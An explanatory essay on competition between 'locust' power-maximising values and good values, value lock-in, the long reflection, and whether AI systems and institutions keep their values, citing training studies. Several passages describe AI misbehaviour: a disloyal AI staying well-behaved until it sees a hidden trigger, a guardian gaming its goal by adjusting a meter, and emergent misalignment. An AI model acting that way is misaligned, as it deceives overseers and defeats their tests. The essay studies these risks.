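Wei Dai, who has written about the assumption for years, thinks it is in trouble even without locusts. In *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*, he objects that it treats the future as a fixed total to be divided, when competition can shrink the total. In his model, two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second by using up what they have. If one player spends *a* and the other spends *b*, the first ends up with

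U = (0.5 − a) + a/(a + b).

The first term is what the player keeps of the old galaxy and the second is its share of the new one. The player should keep spending until another unit of effort wins exactly one unit of the new galaxy, which happens when b/(a + b)² = 1. If both players reason this way, each spends 0.25 and ends up with 0.75. If they had split the new galaxy peacefully, each would have had 1.

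This is a serious loss, but both players suffer it equally, so the model by itself shows negative-sum competition and no disadvantage for good values. A disadvantage appears if the second player is a locust that spends its whole 0.5. The first player then does best by spending about 0.21, which leaves it with 0.59 in total. The locust takes 71% of the new galaxy, so it has more to spend than its opponent in the next race.

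Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that a tiny fraction of the available resources would probably be enough to send an enormous number of probes at close to maximum speed, so burning more would gain very little. He also thought strongly locust-like values weren't that likely. He wasn't very confident about the physics and said he hadn't looked into it seriously.

The speed-of-light limit gives him some support. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, a probe that travels ten billion light-years at 99.9% of the speed of light arrives 91 million years before one moving at 99%, but needs about 3.5 times as much energy per kilogram. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% saves only another nine million years and more than triples the energy again. Nothing can travel 1% faster than a probe moving at 99.1% of the speed of light, so Carlsmith's locust would have to save time some other way, perhaps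 by building its probes more quickly at each stop. Wei Dai answers that the locust could also spend the extra resources on more ships, including warships.

Wei Dai's other example is about threats. Two players, A and B, each value their own victory at 3, and both get nothing if both lose. A gets 2 if B wins, but B gets nothing if A wins. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of both losing. If A passes, B gets the same options. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

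B would press the button, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is more than 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A can therefore expect 1.8 from pressing, 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from passing, and 2 from surrendering, so A surrenders and B wins without anyone pressing the button. The players have the same tools, and B wins because A has more to lose from a disaster. Even easy negotiation wouldn't help A, because B would have the more credible threat.

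### Other disadvantages of caring

Carlsmith gives several more ways in which good values could be a handicap, most of which overlap with Christiano's list. A paperclip maximiser may be willing to lie, cheat and steal when an agent with moral principles isn't. Dropping the principles doesn't fully solve this, because the most effective methods might themselves involve the suffering or tyranny that a utilitarian wants to prevent. Carlsmith thinks a hundred years of evidence is too little to tell which of all possible political systems are most competitive, though people sometimes point out that liberal societies have beaten dictatorships so far.

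Good agents may also be easier to threaten because they have someone to protect. Christiano notes that an AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague, which an AI that serves humans can't ignore. In the extreme case, the AI that serves humans could put people into cold storage and revive them once it was safe, though he thinks this almost certainly won't be necessary. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that better technology for extortion would favour callous human groups, because a group that values many lives, including its own, can't credibly threaten to destroy them.

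Having several AI systems that care about people might not be enough to keep people safe. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models care for humans as a public good among such systems. All of them benefit when any one provides it, so each has a reason to leave providing it to the others. In the paper's scenario, which is illustrative and not a forecast, mutually beneficial relations between humans and AI end sooner if selection acts on AI variants than if the mix of variants stays fixed. A happy population that relied on others for protection would have the same problem.

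Agents that don't mind what their successors value can save the resources others use to prevent value drift. Shulman's probes suggest that this saving could be very small if preventing drift only requires copying an instruction accurately.

Persuasion may be a bigger problem. Christiano worries that it might be easier to convert people to a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than to subtler values. If an AI does whatever a particular person wants, a rival can also redirect it just by changing that person's mind. People could protect themselves by talking to one another only under tightly controlled conditions, but that might be a greater sacrifice for the extremely sociable society Gómez-Emilsson has in mind than for most.

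Finally, being careful takes time. Carlsmith imagines an agent whose strategy causes a lot of suffering and who would be appalled if it stopped to think, but never does. A commenter on the transcript of Carlsmith's talk adds that in a race to launch space probes, anyone who wanted to reflect first would be at a disadvantage. The same commenter raises vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would destroy everything it reached. If triggering it took few resources, a reckless minority could ruin the future for everyone, and the majority couldn't undo the damage no matter how many resources it had.

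How much these handicaps matter depends on the rival. An audience member pointed out that agents with bad values may have scruples or dependants too. Carlsmith conceded that his argument is "a little cheat-sy", because he can pick whichever competitor would be hardest for good values to beat. He finds some hope in this, since real competition might never produce that competitor. But even without a complete locust, selection could gradually move a population towards locust-like values if agents that value power for its own sake do slightly better than those that want it for something else.

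Another reader of the transcript suggests that people disagree about strategy-stealing partly because they mean two things by "values". Some values are ways of surviving, like those of animals or traditional cultures. Others are goals unrelated to how an agent survives, like making paperclips or maximising happiness. An agent with such a goal can adopt a rival's way of life and keep the goal, but a community whose values are its way of life gives them up by living like its rival. Strategy-stealing is therefore much more useful to someone who wants the universe to contain as much happiness as possible than to someone who wants to protect a particular happy society.

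### What a locust world might contain

If locusts did win, the result might not be worthless. Carlsmith says "locust" is a biased label and wonders whether "power maximiser" would be fairer. Such beings would probably have to be extremely intelligent to build spaceships and outthink one another. If any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, their world would contain a lot of consciousness. They might also cooperate and live in something like a changing ecosystem, which would at least be more interesting than endless identical paperclips.

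Carlsmith is less hopeful about other things people value. He can imagine that pleasure comes from agents getting what they want, but finds this harder to believe than the equivalent claim about consciousness. Some people think that beauty is just good function, as in a gazelle, but missiles also function well and he doesn't find them very beautiful. Cooperation may give the strong a reason to be nice to each other but not to the weak.

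Beren Millidge, in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), is more optimistic about competition. He points out that plankton compete fiercely for sunlight in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single type has replaced the rest. An organism with limited energy can't be best at everything, and when one type becomes very common, others can gain by specialising in beating it. Human values also arose from competition. Groups that cooperated beat individuals who didn't, and in Millidge's view affection helps people cooperate while anger helps them punish cheats. He thinks a society of many AI systems might evolve similar values for similar reasons.

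He also says this would require the agents to have roughly equal power, opportunities to gain from trade, and repeated dealings in which they remember how others behaved. Their computing power must also be limited. Millidge regards rules such as "thou shalt not steal" as shortcuts that save people from working out every time whether theft would benefit them. An AI that could do the calculation might cooperate just as reliably without having what philosophers would call values.

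One reader of *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, the forum version of the talk, thinks AI systems would become capable enough to work out when to cooperate or explore, and would then have no need for friendship or curiosity. The reader wants real friendship to exist in the distant future and doesn't see calculated cooperation as a substitute. Even if the AI systems really held these values, the requirement of equal power would leave out anyone much weaker than them. For example, people evolved to cooperate with one another but still farm animals.

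*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) questions whether a single-minded competitor is possible. It argues that an intelligence flexible enough to handle a complex world couldn't let one rigid goal, such as making paperclips, determine all its decisions. Evolved creatures have many inconsistent values that hold each other in check, and the paper describes this as a source of robustness. If so, a paperclip maximiser might lose to agents with more varied aims. But a locust is less rigid, since it can change its methods and intermediate aims whenever that helps it grow. A mixture of values can also be robust without including any concern for how others feel.

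Carlsmith doesn't rely on any of these hopes. Power and goodness may go together now, but he expects that strong enough competition for power will favor power at the expense of goodness wherever the two differ. Nobody understands consciousness well enough to say whether it would survive, and a locust world could also contain war and a great deal of suffering. He compares it to wild nature, which some people consider a mix of good and bad and others consider mostly bad. He thinks completely unrestrained competition could plausibly be terrible, so we shouldn't risk it, and that the best futures would probably require restraining locust-like values, despite the dangers of giving anyone the power to do so.

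## The case for keeping early decisions reversible

An authority strong enough to restrain locust-like competitors could also make a mistake that nobody else could correct. Ord and MacAskill therefore want humanity to get out of danger while making as few permanent choices as possible. People could decide what to do with the universe later, when they understand more.

In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity first reach "existential security", where the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. People would then work out what they really want during a long reflection, and act on the answer only afterwards. A forum post called *What is existential security* collects Ord's main passages on the first phase. The risk must keep shrinking, as with a regime's risk of falling, but it need not reach zero. If the risk of catastrophe started at 1% per century and fell by a tenth each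 century, humanity would have about a 90% chance of never suffering one.

MacAskill described the long reflection in a 2018 interview, reproduced in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020). He imagined ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable before anyone settled the stars. He compared this to thinking about your values before you choose a career. If humanity lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is the same fraction of its lifespan as seven hours of an 80-year life. AI systems could supply arguments and even new moral experiences, but MacAskill thought it would be reckless to tell them to work out what is right and then do it.

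Ord wants people to be confident of their broad aims before taking any bold step that might be irreversible. His examples include genetically improving human biology, so he would postpone the permanent changes that Pearce and Gómez-Emilsson hope for.

MacAskill has since adopted a broader idea, which he calls "viatopia" in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026). It is a halfway stage from which a society is well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody can yet describe that future. He thinks societies can aim for this stage first, much as people lost in the wilderness might climb to higher ground before they know where they are going. More exactly, a viatopia's expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible" outcome, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

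MacAskill rejects designing a utopia because past utopias look terrible to later generations. He also thinks solving problems one at a time won't be enough when superintelligent AI creates many of them at once. The viatopia he proposes instead would have things that are useful for almost any goal, such as wealth, scientific knowledge and ways of avoiding war. It would also keep many futures possible and help better arguments win. The long reflection is one form it could take, but he warns against assuming the reflection must take a long time, since superintelligent AI could do an enormous amount of thinking quickly.

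### How much a small mistake could cost

The case for caution is stronger if a future can be pleasant and still miss most of what was possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that it can. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with no war and very little animal suffering. This world might still go badly wrong without anyone in it objecting. It might treat digital minds as property, stay in one solar system when it could fill billions of galaxies, or ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural.

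Their simplest model multiplies several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each with a score between 0 and 1:

V = x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ.

If a world's value is the product of its scores on several factors, a world that scores 1 on four factors and 0.1 on a fifth has a value of only 0.1, although its average score is 0.82. Suppose there are five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average future is then worth about 0.03, while the best one in a thousand are worth at least 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures reach 0.24, half that level.

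This result depends on multiplying the factors. If we averaged them instead, the typical future would score about 0.5, and one bad factor out of five could lower the score by at most a fifth of the maximum. Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that the standard for a near-best future is demanding on most plausible moral views, including those that don't multiply factors. They concede that this isn't intuitively obvious. It implies that we should prefer a gamble with a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction to a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful.

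Locking in a state of well-being would be especially risky on this view. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future full of "happiness machines", minds in permanent bliss with no meaningful autonomy or growth. This could be close to the best use of resources if only experience matters, but it could waste almost everything if knowledge and friendship matter too. Conversely, a society of rich and active lives would be very wasteful if bliss were all that counted.

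Even someone who is sure that only experience matters might choose the wrong experience. In a survey that Moorhouse and MacAskill cite, over half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Memory is a poor measure of intensity, but if the best states really are that far above the others, the first good state people learn to produce reliably may be far from the best available.

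### The value of waiting

Waiting is dangerous too, because someone else may act first. Suppose a group could lock in its values now, with a 0.6 chance of choosing the right ones. After reflection, the chance would be 0.9. While the group waits, there is a probability *q* that somebody else locks in a worthless outcome. If the right values are worth 1 and the wrong ones 0, locking in now is worth 0.6 and waiting is worth

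0.9 × (1 − q).

Waiting is better if this is more than 0.6, so *q* must be below one third. If reflection raised the chance of being right only to 0.65, *q* would have to be below about 8%.

The limit also falls if a near miss has some value. If the wrong values are half as good as the right ones, locking in now is worth 0.8 and waiting is worth 0.95 × (1 − *q*), so *q* must be below about 16%. Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument matters here because the more value a small error destroys, the more risk it is worth taking to avoid one. If a rival would instead create a world of suffering as bad as the right world is good, and the group's own mistakes are again worth nothing, the limit is also about 16%.

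A long reflection has to keep this risk low for a long time. A total risk of one third, spread evenly, allows about 0.4% per century over 10,000 years, compared with about 4% per year over ten years. A rival wouldn't need to make its rule permanent immediately, since it could use a temporary advantage to reach lock-in escape velocity.

The risk also depends on what people expect of one another. Two groups that would both prefer to wait may both act early if each thinks there is more than a one in three chance that the other will. MacAskill argues for openly removing the possibility of value lock-in, in a passage from *What We Owe the Future* quoted in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (Schliesser, 2023). If everyone knew lock-in had been ruled out, he argues, nobody would have to neglect AI safety or use military force to achieve it first.

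In his 2026 essay, MacAskill asks whether we should accelerate AI to cure diseases sooner, or slow it down and invest in wisdom, security and the ability to coordinate. He says that decisions made during the transition to superintelligence could set the course of the future indefinitely. He uses this possible irreversibility to argue for aiming at viatopia, but he doesn't recommend a slowdown.

### Decisions that could bind everyone later

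Most decisions are reversible because someone eventually wants to reverse them and can. Some early decisions could remove the desire or the ability to do so.

One early decision is what goals to give AI that enforces laws. A dominant government or alliance would probably choose them, perhaps with the company that built the AI. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, published by Forethought, describes an arrangement in which the AI also watches for attempts to build police or military AI that isn't loyal to the constitution. Reformers would then have no force of their own if the official procedures failed them. The founders could keep the constitution revisable by having the AI enforce an amendment procedure along with the other rules. Countries could also put end dates on treaties that AI enforces.

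Whoever could launch first would make the first allocation of space resources, unless governments agreed on a procedure beforehand. "Finders keepers" would favour the most powerful groups of the time, and an auction would favour the richest. Equal shares would give ten billion people two galaxies each, based on Moorhouse and MacAskill's estimate of 20 billion reachable galaxies, but some owners might waste theirs or use them to do harm. Any allocation for settlement would be a disaster for people who want the cosmos to remain a nature reserve.

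If star systems turn out to be easy to defend, their first owners could keep them indefinitely. People could claim systems without yet deciding how to use them. MacAskill mentions probes that would build radio telescopes on arrival to receive further instructions. This would give people more time to think, but whoever sent the instructions would have enormous power.

AI companies, governments and parents would all help decide what new minds are like. Their decisions would be hard to undo because the new minds would probably approve of their own design and might soon outnumber everyone else. If fast-growing populations of digital minds could vote, they would come to control most elections. If they had no rights, people might treat them much worse than they should. So neither giving them the vote nor denying them rights would keep the question open. Makers could leave new minds free to form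 their own moral views, so that later generations could correct earlier mistakes. Governments could also limit how fast any one design multiplied until they had seen how the first examples turned out.

Self-modification starts as an individual's decision, although a church or political party might press for it. In MacAskill's example, a religious zealot makes himself unable to doubt his faith, so he won't want to reverse the change even if nobody prevents him. MacAskill worries about this mainly when the people who modify themselves will hold power for a very long time. They could make the change expire unless they renewed it, or give an unmodified copy of themselves the authority to reverse it. The copy resembles Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's proposal to reload an AI system's original version before important decisions. It would work only if the modified person couldn't alter or overrule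 it.

A universal change to human mood would combine several of these problems. Parents and doctors might begin it, but only governments could make it universal, because some people would otherwise go on having children in the old way. The children would inherit genes they hadn't chosen, and after a few generations perhaps nobody would remember life before the change. Doctors could try temporary treatments before altering inherited genes, and they could keep a record of the original genomes. The best safeguard would be a group of unchanged people who could judge the new way of life from outside, but a universal programme would leave no such group.

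### Whether contented people would notice a mistake

Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that future people might engineer themselves and their children to be very satisfied with circumstances that are mediocre compared with what is possible. Discontent is unpleasant, but it makes people look for what is wrong. Today, people who get what they wanted tend to discover that something else is missing. A higher set-point for satisfaction might free them from this restlessness but make them less likely to notice what their society lacks.

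Pearce's gradients of bliss would preserve some of this motive, but only for mistakes that make somebody feel worse. If a happy society were wrong about which of its machines are conscious, or had lost an emotion whose value nobody remembers, its members could feel the same as if they had made no mistake.

According to a commenter on *The long reflection as the great stagnation*, people often become committed altruists because they are desperate about the state of the world, so people who reflect in comfort, after every urgent problem has been dealt with, may develop different values. The commenter doesn't say that these values would be worse.

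People's approval of the present is weak evidence that history has gone well. MacAskill said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that if the Nazis had won the Second World War, people would now be glad of the "moral progress" that followed. A very happy society would therefore need to check for mistakes in ways that don't depend on how its members feel. It could pay some of them to argue that it had gone wrong, and stay in contact with societies that had chosen differently. No one has raised a whole population's happiness set-points, so we don't know how seriously very happy people would take such criticism, though misery can distort judgement too.

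### Objections to waiting

One objection to delay is that galaxies recede beyond our reach every year, but Ord estimates the loss at only about one part in five billion per year. At that rate, reflecting for 10,000 years would lose about two millionths of the total, and reflecting for a million years would lose about 0.02%.

The harm to people living through the delay could be much more serious. Ten thousand years is about 400 generations, and if they all had to live with today's set-points, there would be a huge amount of avoidable suffering. But a drug that improves someone's mood and wears off when they stop taking it doesn't determine the far future. Doctors could offer such drugs during a long reflection, and only attempts to make a state of mind universal and permanent would have to wait.

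Reflection might also fail to produce agreement. MacAskill hopes that well-informed people with enough time would converge, and says that if they didn't, he would be more doubtful that there is a correct answer. In that case, he suggests a compromise in which part of civilisation pursues art and other familiar kinds of flourishing, while other large parts pursue pure bliss. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that people are bad at philosophy without realising it, and that the long process of fixing this may not succeed. If reflection left the chance of being right at 0.6, any risk in waiting would make it the worse choice.

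The chance could even fall. *The long reflection as the great stagnation* argues that a society without war, growth or space settlement might reason worse, because it would suffer less for its mistakes. Ideas that spread because they are fun to believe, or because believers shame everyone else, would then compete better against true ones. Ideas would go on competing as replicators after societies had stopped. The essay's evidence is thin. It relies partly on Japan's period of isolation, which led to no great advance that the author knows of, and on the author's view that ideologies with little regard for truth have taken hold more in universities than in businesses.

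Ord would address the general problem by encouraging rigorous debate, so that an idea's truth does more to help it spread. The stagnation essay proposes letting both growth and settlement continue during the reflection. Growth fits easily into MacAskill's viatopia, which includes material abundance. Settlement is harder to allow, because it is one of the choices the reflection is meant to inform.

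Hanson argues in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021) that keeping the world open for so long would require far too much control. Many small choices add up within a few decades to changes that people could reverse only with enormous difficulty. Preventing this for centuries would take an actual world government, much more intrusive than one that only had to prevent nuclear war or pandemics. People might get used to a static world and come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block it forever. Felix Stocker asks in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), which Hanson quotes, why people who could run a collective philosophy project for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

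Ord asks for less than this. He would postpone bold steps that might settle the future, without preventing all change, and he guesses that existential security needs only a bare minimum of binding international rules. Hanson's objection still has some force, because the steps Ord would postpone include changes to human biology, and a ban on those would have to reach every clinic that could make them. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* adds that reducing existential risk unavoidably involves trade-offs with keeping moral options open, so it may be a mistake to treat security and reflection as separate stages.

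Lukas Gloor, whose essay MichaelA also excerpts, thinks people overrate the value of keeping options open, particularly from the point of view of those who most want to prevent suffering. He argues that if careful and compassionate people end up in control, they will already have avoided most of the bad futures. The greater danger is that the outcome will become irreversible before such people have any say. This danger is part of *q* in the waiting calculation, and reflection alone does not reduce it.

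Finally, not everyone wants an open future. *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, a review of MacAskill's book, notes that openness is a controversial value and that future generations may regret it. Schliesser objects that neither the living nor the unborn have authorised MacAskill's movement to act as humanity's legislator. He also thinks real pluralism has to tolerate closed-minded people, and that MacAskill has no political theory that takes their disagreement seriously. Leaving everyone free to lock things in would also impose a future on people who hadn't agreed to it, so some decision is unavoidable, but this doesn't establish who has the right to make it.

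### Institutions open only to endorsed change

Keeping the future open requires lasting institutions, because without them the most aggressive ideology might eventually suppress all the others. In a passage from *What We Owe the Future* that appears on Overcoming Bias, MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox" in which we have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

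In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest a compromise: an institution could be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. A vote could change its laws, but a coup, an invasion or a copying error couldn't. They think an institution could probably prevent revolutions and still let its population change the system. A happy society set up this way would be protected from outside takeover, but its members could still decide to end their way of life.

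The institution would still have to make something permanent, even if only the rule for changing its other rules. Otherwise, a majority could vote to abolish voting. A mistake in this permanent core would be as hard to correct as any other locked-in mistake, which is a reason to keep the core small. If each clause had an independent 95% chance of being right, a core of five clauses would have a 77% chance of being entirely right, and a core of fifty clauses only an 8% chance.

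The endorsed sources of change, such as elections and deliberation, also need protection. A government that designed its voters' minds or controlled their moods could hold free elections and never lose. Similarly, a company or party could steer deliberation if it controlled the AI advisers everybody relied on. An amendment procedure therefore keeps the future open only if limits exist on how far anyone can shape the people who will use it. Those limits would rule out making bliss permanent in a way that left people unable to want anything else.

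## Whether learning minds and long-lived institutions keep their values

Somebody would have to enforce limits on shaping voters' minds, and an AI that enforced them for a million years would have to keep learning about a changing world. Error correction can keep the founders' instructions intact, but it can't ensure that a mind that keeps learning will still follow them. Hanson doubts that an AGI would keep its values where learning couldn't affect them. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that individual AI systems might drift, but think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to.

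### How a mind can drift without making an error

People's values change when they go hungry, grow older, come under social pressure or hear a new argument. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that this flexibility helped our ancestors. People follow rules of thumb that only roughly track reproductive success, and the best rule depends on a person's age and circumstances. An AI that explicitly pursued the goal its makers trained it for would have less reason to change its values.

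Whether an AGI keeps its values depends largely on how it stores them. If it kept its goals in a separate file, error correction could protect the file and few other precautions would be necessary. If its values were spread across many habits of thought, as people's seem to be, a change in one habit could change what it values. For example, a guardian AI might learn that most complaints from a happy population stop if nobody responds. Ignoring them would save time and nearly always work, but after a few centuries the guardian might treat all complaints as noise, even though every computer involved had worked perfectly.

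*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that value systems are too complex and too implicit for anyone to write as a mathematical function. If so, nobody could write the values that would go in the separate file. The argument starts from how organisms evolved, so it is weaker evidence about minds that people design.

A goal can also lose its meaning when the concepts that define it change. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains. De Blanc imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, its goal may refer to something its new model doesn't contain.

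He tried out a solution on a simpler case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five. A computer program searches for the translation between the two models that best preserves what the agent sees and what happens when it moves. This gives a probability φ(*r*|*s*) that new position *s* corresponds to old position *r*, and the value of each new position is then

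U_new(s) = Σ φ(r|s) × U_old(r).

The new right-hand end almost certainly corresponds to the old one, so the agent still goes there. The new middle position has no clear counterpart and is about equally likely to match either of the old inner positions. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four old positions, the new middle position would be worth about 0.5 and the new fourth position 1, so it would go to the fourth. That is sensible, but the original instructions don't determine whether it is right.

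De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it would need too much computation for large models of the world. He also considers defining the goal by the agent's own sensory inputs, which don't change when its theories do. He finds this unsatisfactory because the agent might manipulate its inputs instead of changing the world.

The guardian of a happy society could face the same problem. Suppose the founders told it to keep everyone's valence above zero, and later research showed that feeling good consists of several processes with no common scale. "Above zero" would no longer have a clear meaning, and the guardian would have to choose a replacement. If the founders had instead told it to keep the reading on a valence meter above zero, it could obey by adjusting the meter.

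### Remedies and what they cost

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose that an institution reload an untouched copy of its original AI for important decisions. The copy would have had no time to drift, but it would have no information about recent events, so somebody would have to brief it. The briefing could change the copy's values or influence its decision, which would give great power to whoever wrote it.

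The paper therefore proposes restoring many copies, presenting the evidence to them in different orders, and letting some copies advise on how to brief the others. Suppose the copies approve a new gene if they read about its benefits first, but reject it if they read about its side effects first. The institution would learn that the order of the evidence affects its judges' verdicts when it shouldn't, but not which verdict the founders would have wanted. The procedure would also take many times as much computing as asking one judge.

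AI systems that do routine work could go back to a tested state at frequent intervals, though they would forget what they had learned since. AI researchers would need longer memories, so less experienced copies might supervise them and approve every new insight or design. The copies might not be able to tell whether an idea was good, but they could block a disaster. Research would be slower, and the supervision could still fail. For example, a disloyal AI could behave well until it saw the factors of a particular enormous number. Its testers couldn't simulate that signal, because the factors are extremely hard to find, but the AI could easily recognise them. Tools for reading an AI's internal computations might reveal the plan, though the three authors are unsure how good such tools will be.

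An institution that banned whole lines of thought could build simple AI to recognise troublesome arguments and keep everyone else away from them. Even an incoherent set of values could last this way, since nobody would discover the incoherence. A happy society that banned research on consciousness would have fewer reasons to doubt its way of life, but could not find out if it had chosen the wrong state.

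These remedies could harm the minds subjected to them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman warn that frequent resets and some of the tests would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds, and that AI systems might matter morally too. To show how thoroughly an institution could check someone's loyalty, they imagine thousands of conversations with digital copies of one person. Some copies would be under great stress or on drugs, and others would spend years in simulated environments. They think it may well be possible to design AI systems that such treatment wouldn't harm. A society that exists to protect good experiences would need to know whether this is possible before it started, because its guardians' suffering could outweigh its citizens' happiness.

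### What history shows

A national constitution is an attempt to make some rules outlast the people who wrote them. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), estimated that half of all national constitutions fail within 19 years. If the risk of failure were the same every year, fewer than 3% would last a century. They also found that constitutions tend to last longer if they are easier to amend, which is encouraging for institutions that are open to endorsed change.

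A document can outlast the values of the people who wrote it. The US Constitution has been in force since 1789, but it protected slavery only until the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865.

Regimes have lasted little longer than constitutions. In a 1999 survey of authoritarian governments since the Second World War, the political scientist Barbara Geddes found that military regimes lasted about nine years on average, regimes built around one leader about fifteen, and single-party regimes more than twenty. A party can replace its leader without collapsing, which may help explain the difference.

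Caplan emphasises the importance of succession in communist states, while Sandberg estimates that ending ageing would add only about four years to an average dictator's rule. Both could be right, because a small average gain could come from a few dictators ruling for decades longer. If one dictator in ten would otherwise die of old age, and each of those would have ruled for another forty years, the average would rise by four years. Those few would be the most secure rulers, and so the most likely to preserve an ideology. Caplan also argues that Soviet party members lost faith partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier, and an immortal leader would not have prevented that.

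Some attitudes have outlasted political regimes. In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), the economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth compared German towns where people had attacked Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50 with towns where they had not. Nearly 600 years later, the towns with medieval attacks were more likely to have anti-Jewish violence in the 1920s and gave more of their votes to the Nazi Party. The link was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration. This hatred is an example of a bad value that lasted even though nobody had designed an institution to preserve it.

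But such studies can exaggerate persistence. Neighbouring places resemble each other in many ways, so two unrelated traits can seem linked. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economic historian Morgan Kelly re-examined more than two dozen persistence studies and found that random geographical patterns often explained modern differences at least as well as the proposed historical causes.

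History gives us some idea of what has made values change, such as conquest, succession, trade and contact with outsiders. We can't use it to predict how long an institution run by AGI would last, because no past institution could consult its founders after their deaths or staff itself entirely with loyal copies. So there is also no historical case of either method preserving an institution's values.

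### What further training does to AI values

Researchers get more direct evidence by training an AI model further and checking whether its answers to moral or political questions change. Developers usually train a language model in stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict huge amounts of text, fine-tuning teaches it to imitate good answers, and preference training rewards answers that people or other models prefer. All of these stages adjust the same network, which has no separate file for values.

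Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed four Llama and Qwen models through the last two stages of training. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed. Fine-tuning changed the models' positions quickly. When the smallest Llama model trained on real chatbot conversations, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. When it trained on artificial examples of people giving instructions, its probability of giving a supportive answer rose by 15 points instead. The people who compiled these datasets mainly wanted to teach models to follow instructions.

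Preference training with two popular datasets usually changed these positions much less, though one method raised supportive answers on climate change by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues think the effect was usually small because the preferred and rejected answers differed more in style than in values. They then built 9,453 pairs of clearly conflicting answers. Training on these pairs with a method called DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points when the model already leaned that way, but moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. Another method, PPO, changed almost nothing, because it penalises a model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. Developers can therefore use such a penalty to make values harder to change, but it also preserves values that the model picked up by accident.

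Values from pretraining can be even harder to change. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) calls a model elastic if a small amount of data can move it back towards its state before a much larger amount of alignment training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes this to models seeing far more ordinary text than alignment examples, which gives the ordinary text more influence. If so, resistance to change is concerning, because the most durable values come from whatever people happened to write.

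Developers could respond by putting the values they want into the training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and gave them choices between an aligned and a misaligned action. A model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. When about 1% of the training text described AI systems behaving well in difficult situations, this fell to 9%. After both models went through identical further training and were told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% and 9%, so the early difference largely persisted.

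Stories about AI behaving badly didn't have the same lasting effect. They raised the initial rate of misaligned choices to 51%, but after further training the rate was lower for that model than for the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away if a model has been trained on more examples of it.

Good values can also weaken during training that has nothing to do with them. *Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) describes a small Llama model trained on 3,000 artificial texts about compassion for animals. The model scored 60.2% on 30 English questions about animal welfare. Fine-tuning it on general helpfulness lowered the score to 35.7%, while fine-tuning it on computer code instead gave 65.2%, which was not significantly different from the original score. The helpfulness data contained no arguments against compassion,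 but the researchers think it may have competed for the same parts of the network, and that pressure to agree with users may also discourage concern for animals. The test was short and a single AI judge marked it, but the large drop suggests that an institution would need to monitor its AI systems' values even when it was only training them to be more useful.

### Narrow lessons and broad changes

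Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial data, and its rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from zero to 40.7%. Adjusting the model's internal activity in the direction of honesty then lowered the rate to between 20% and 25%.

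A leading explanation is that models learn many characters during pretraining, including villains, and that bad examples lead a model to act like one of them. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found internal features in four models that seem to represent such characters. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model could raise its rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62%. The researchers searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents.

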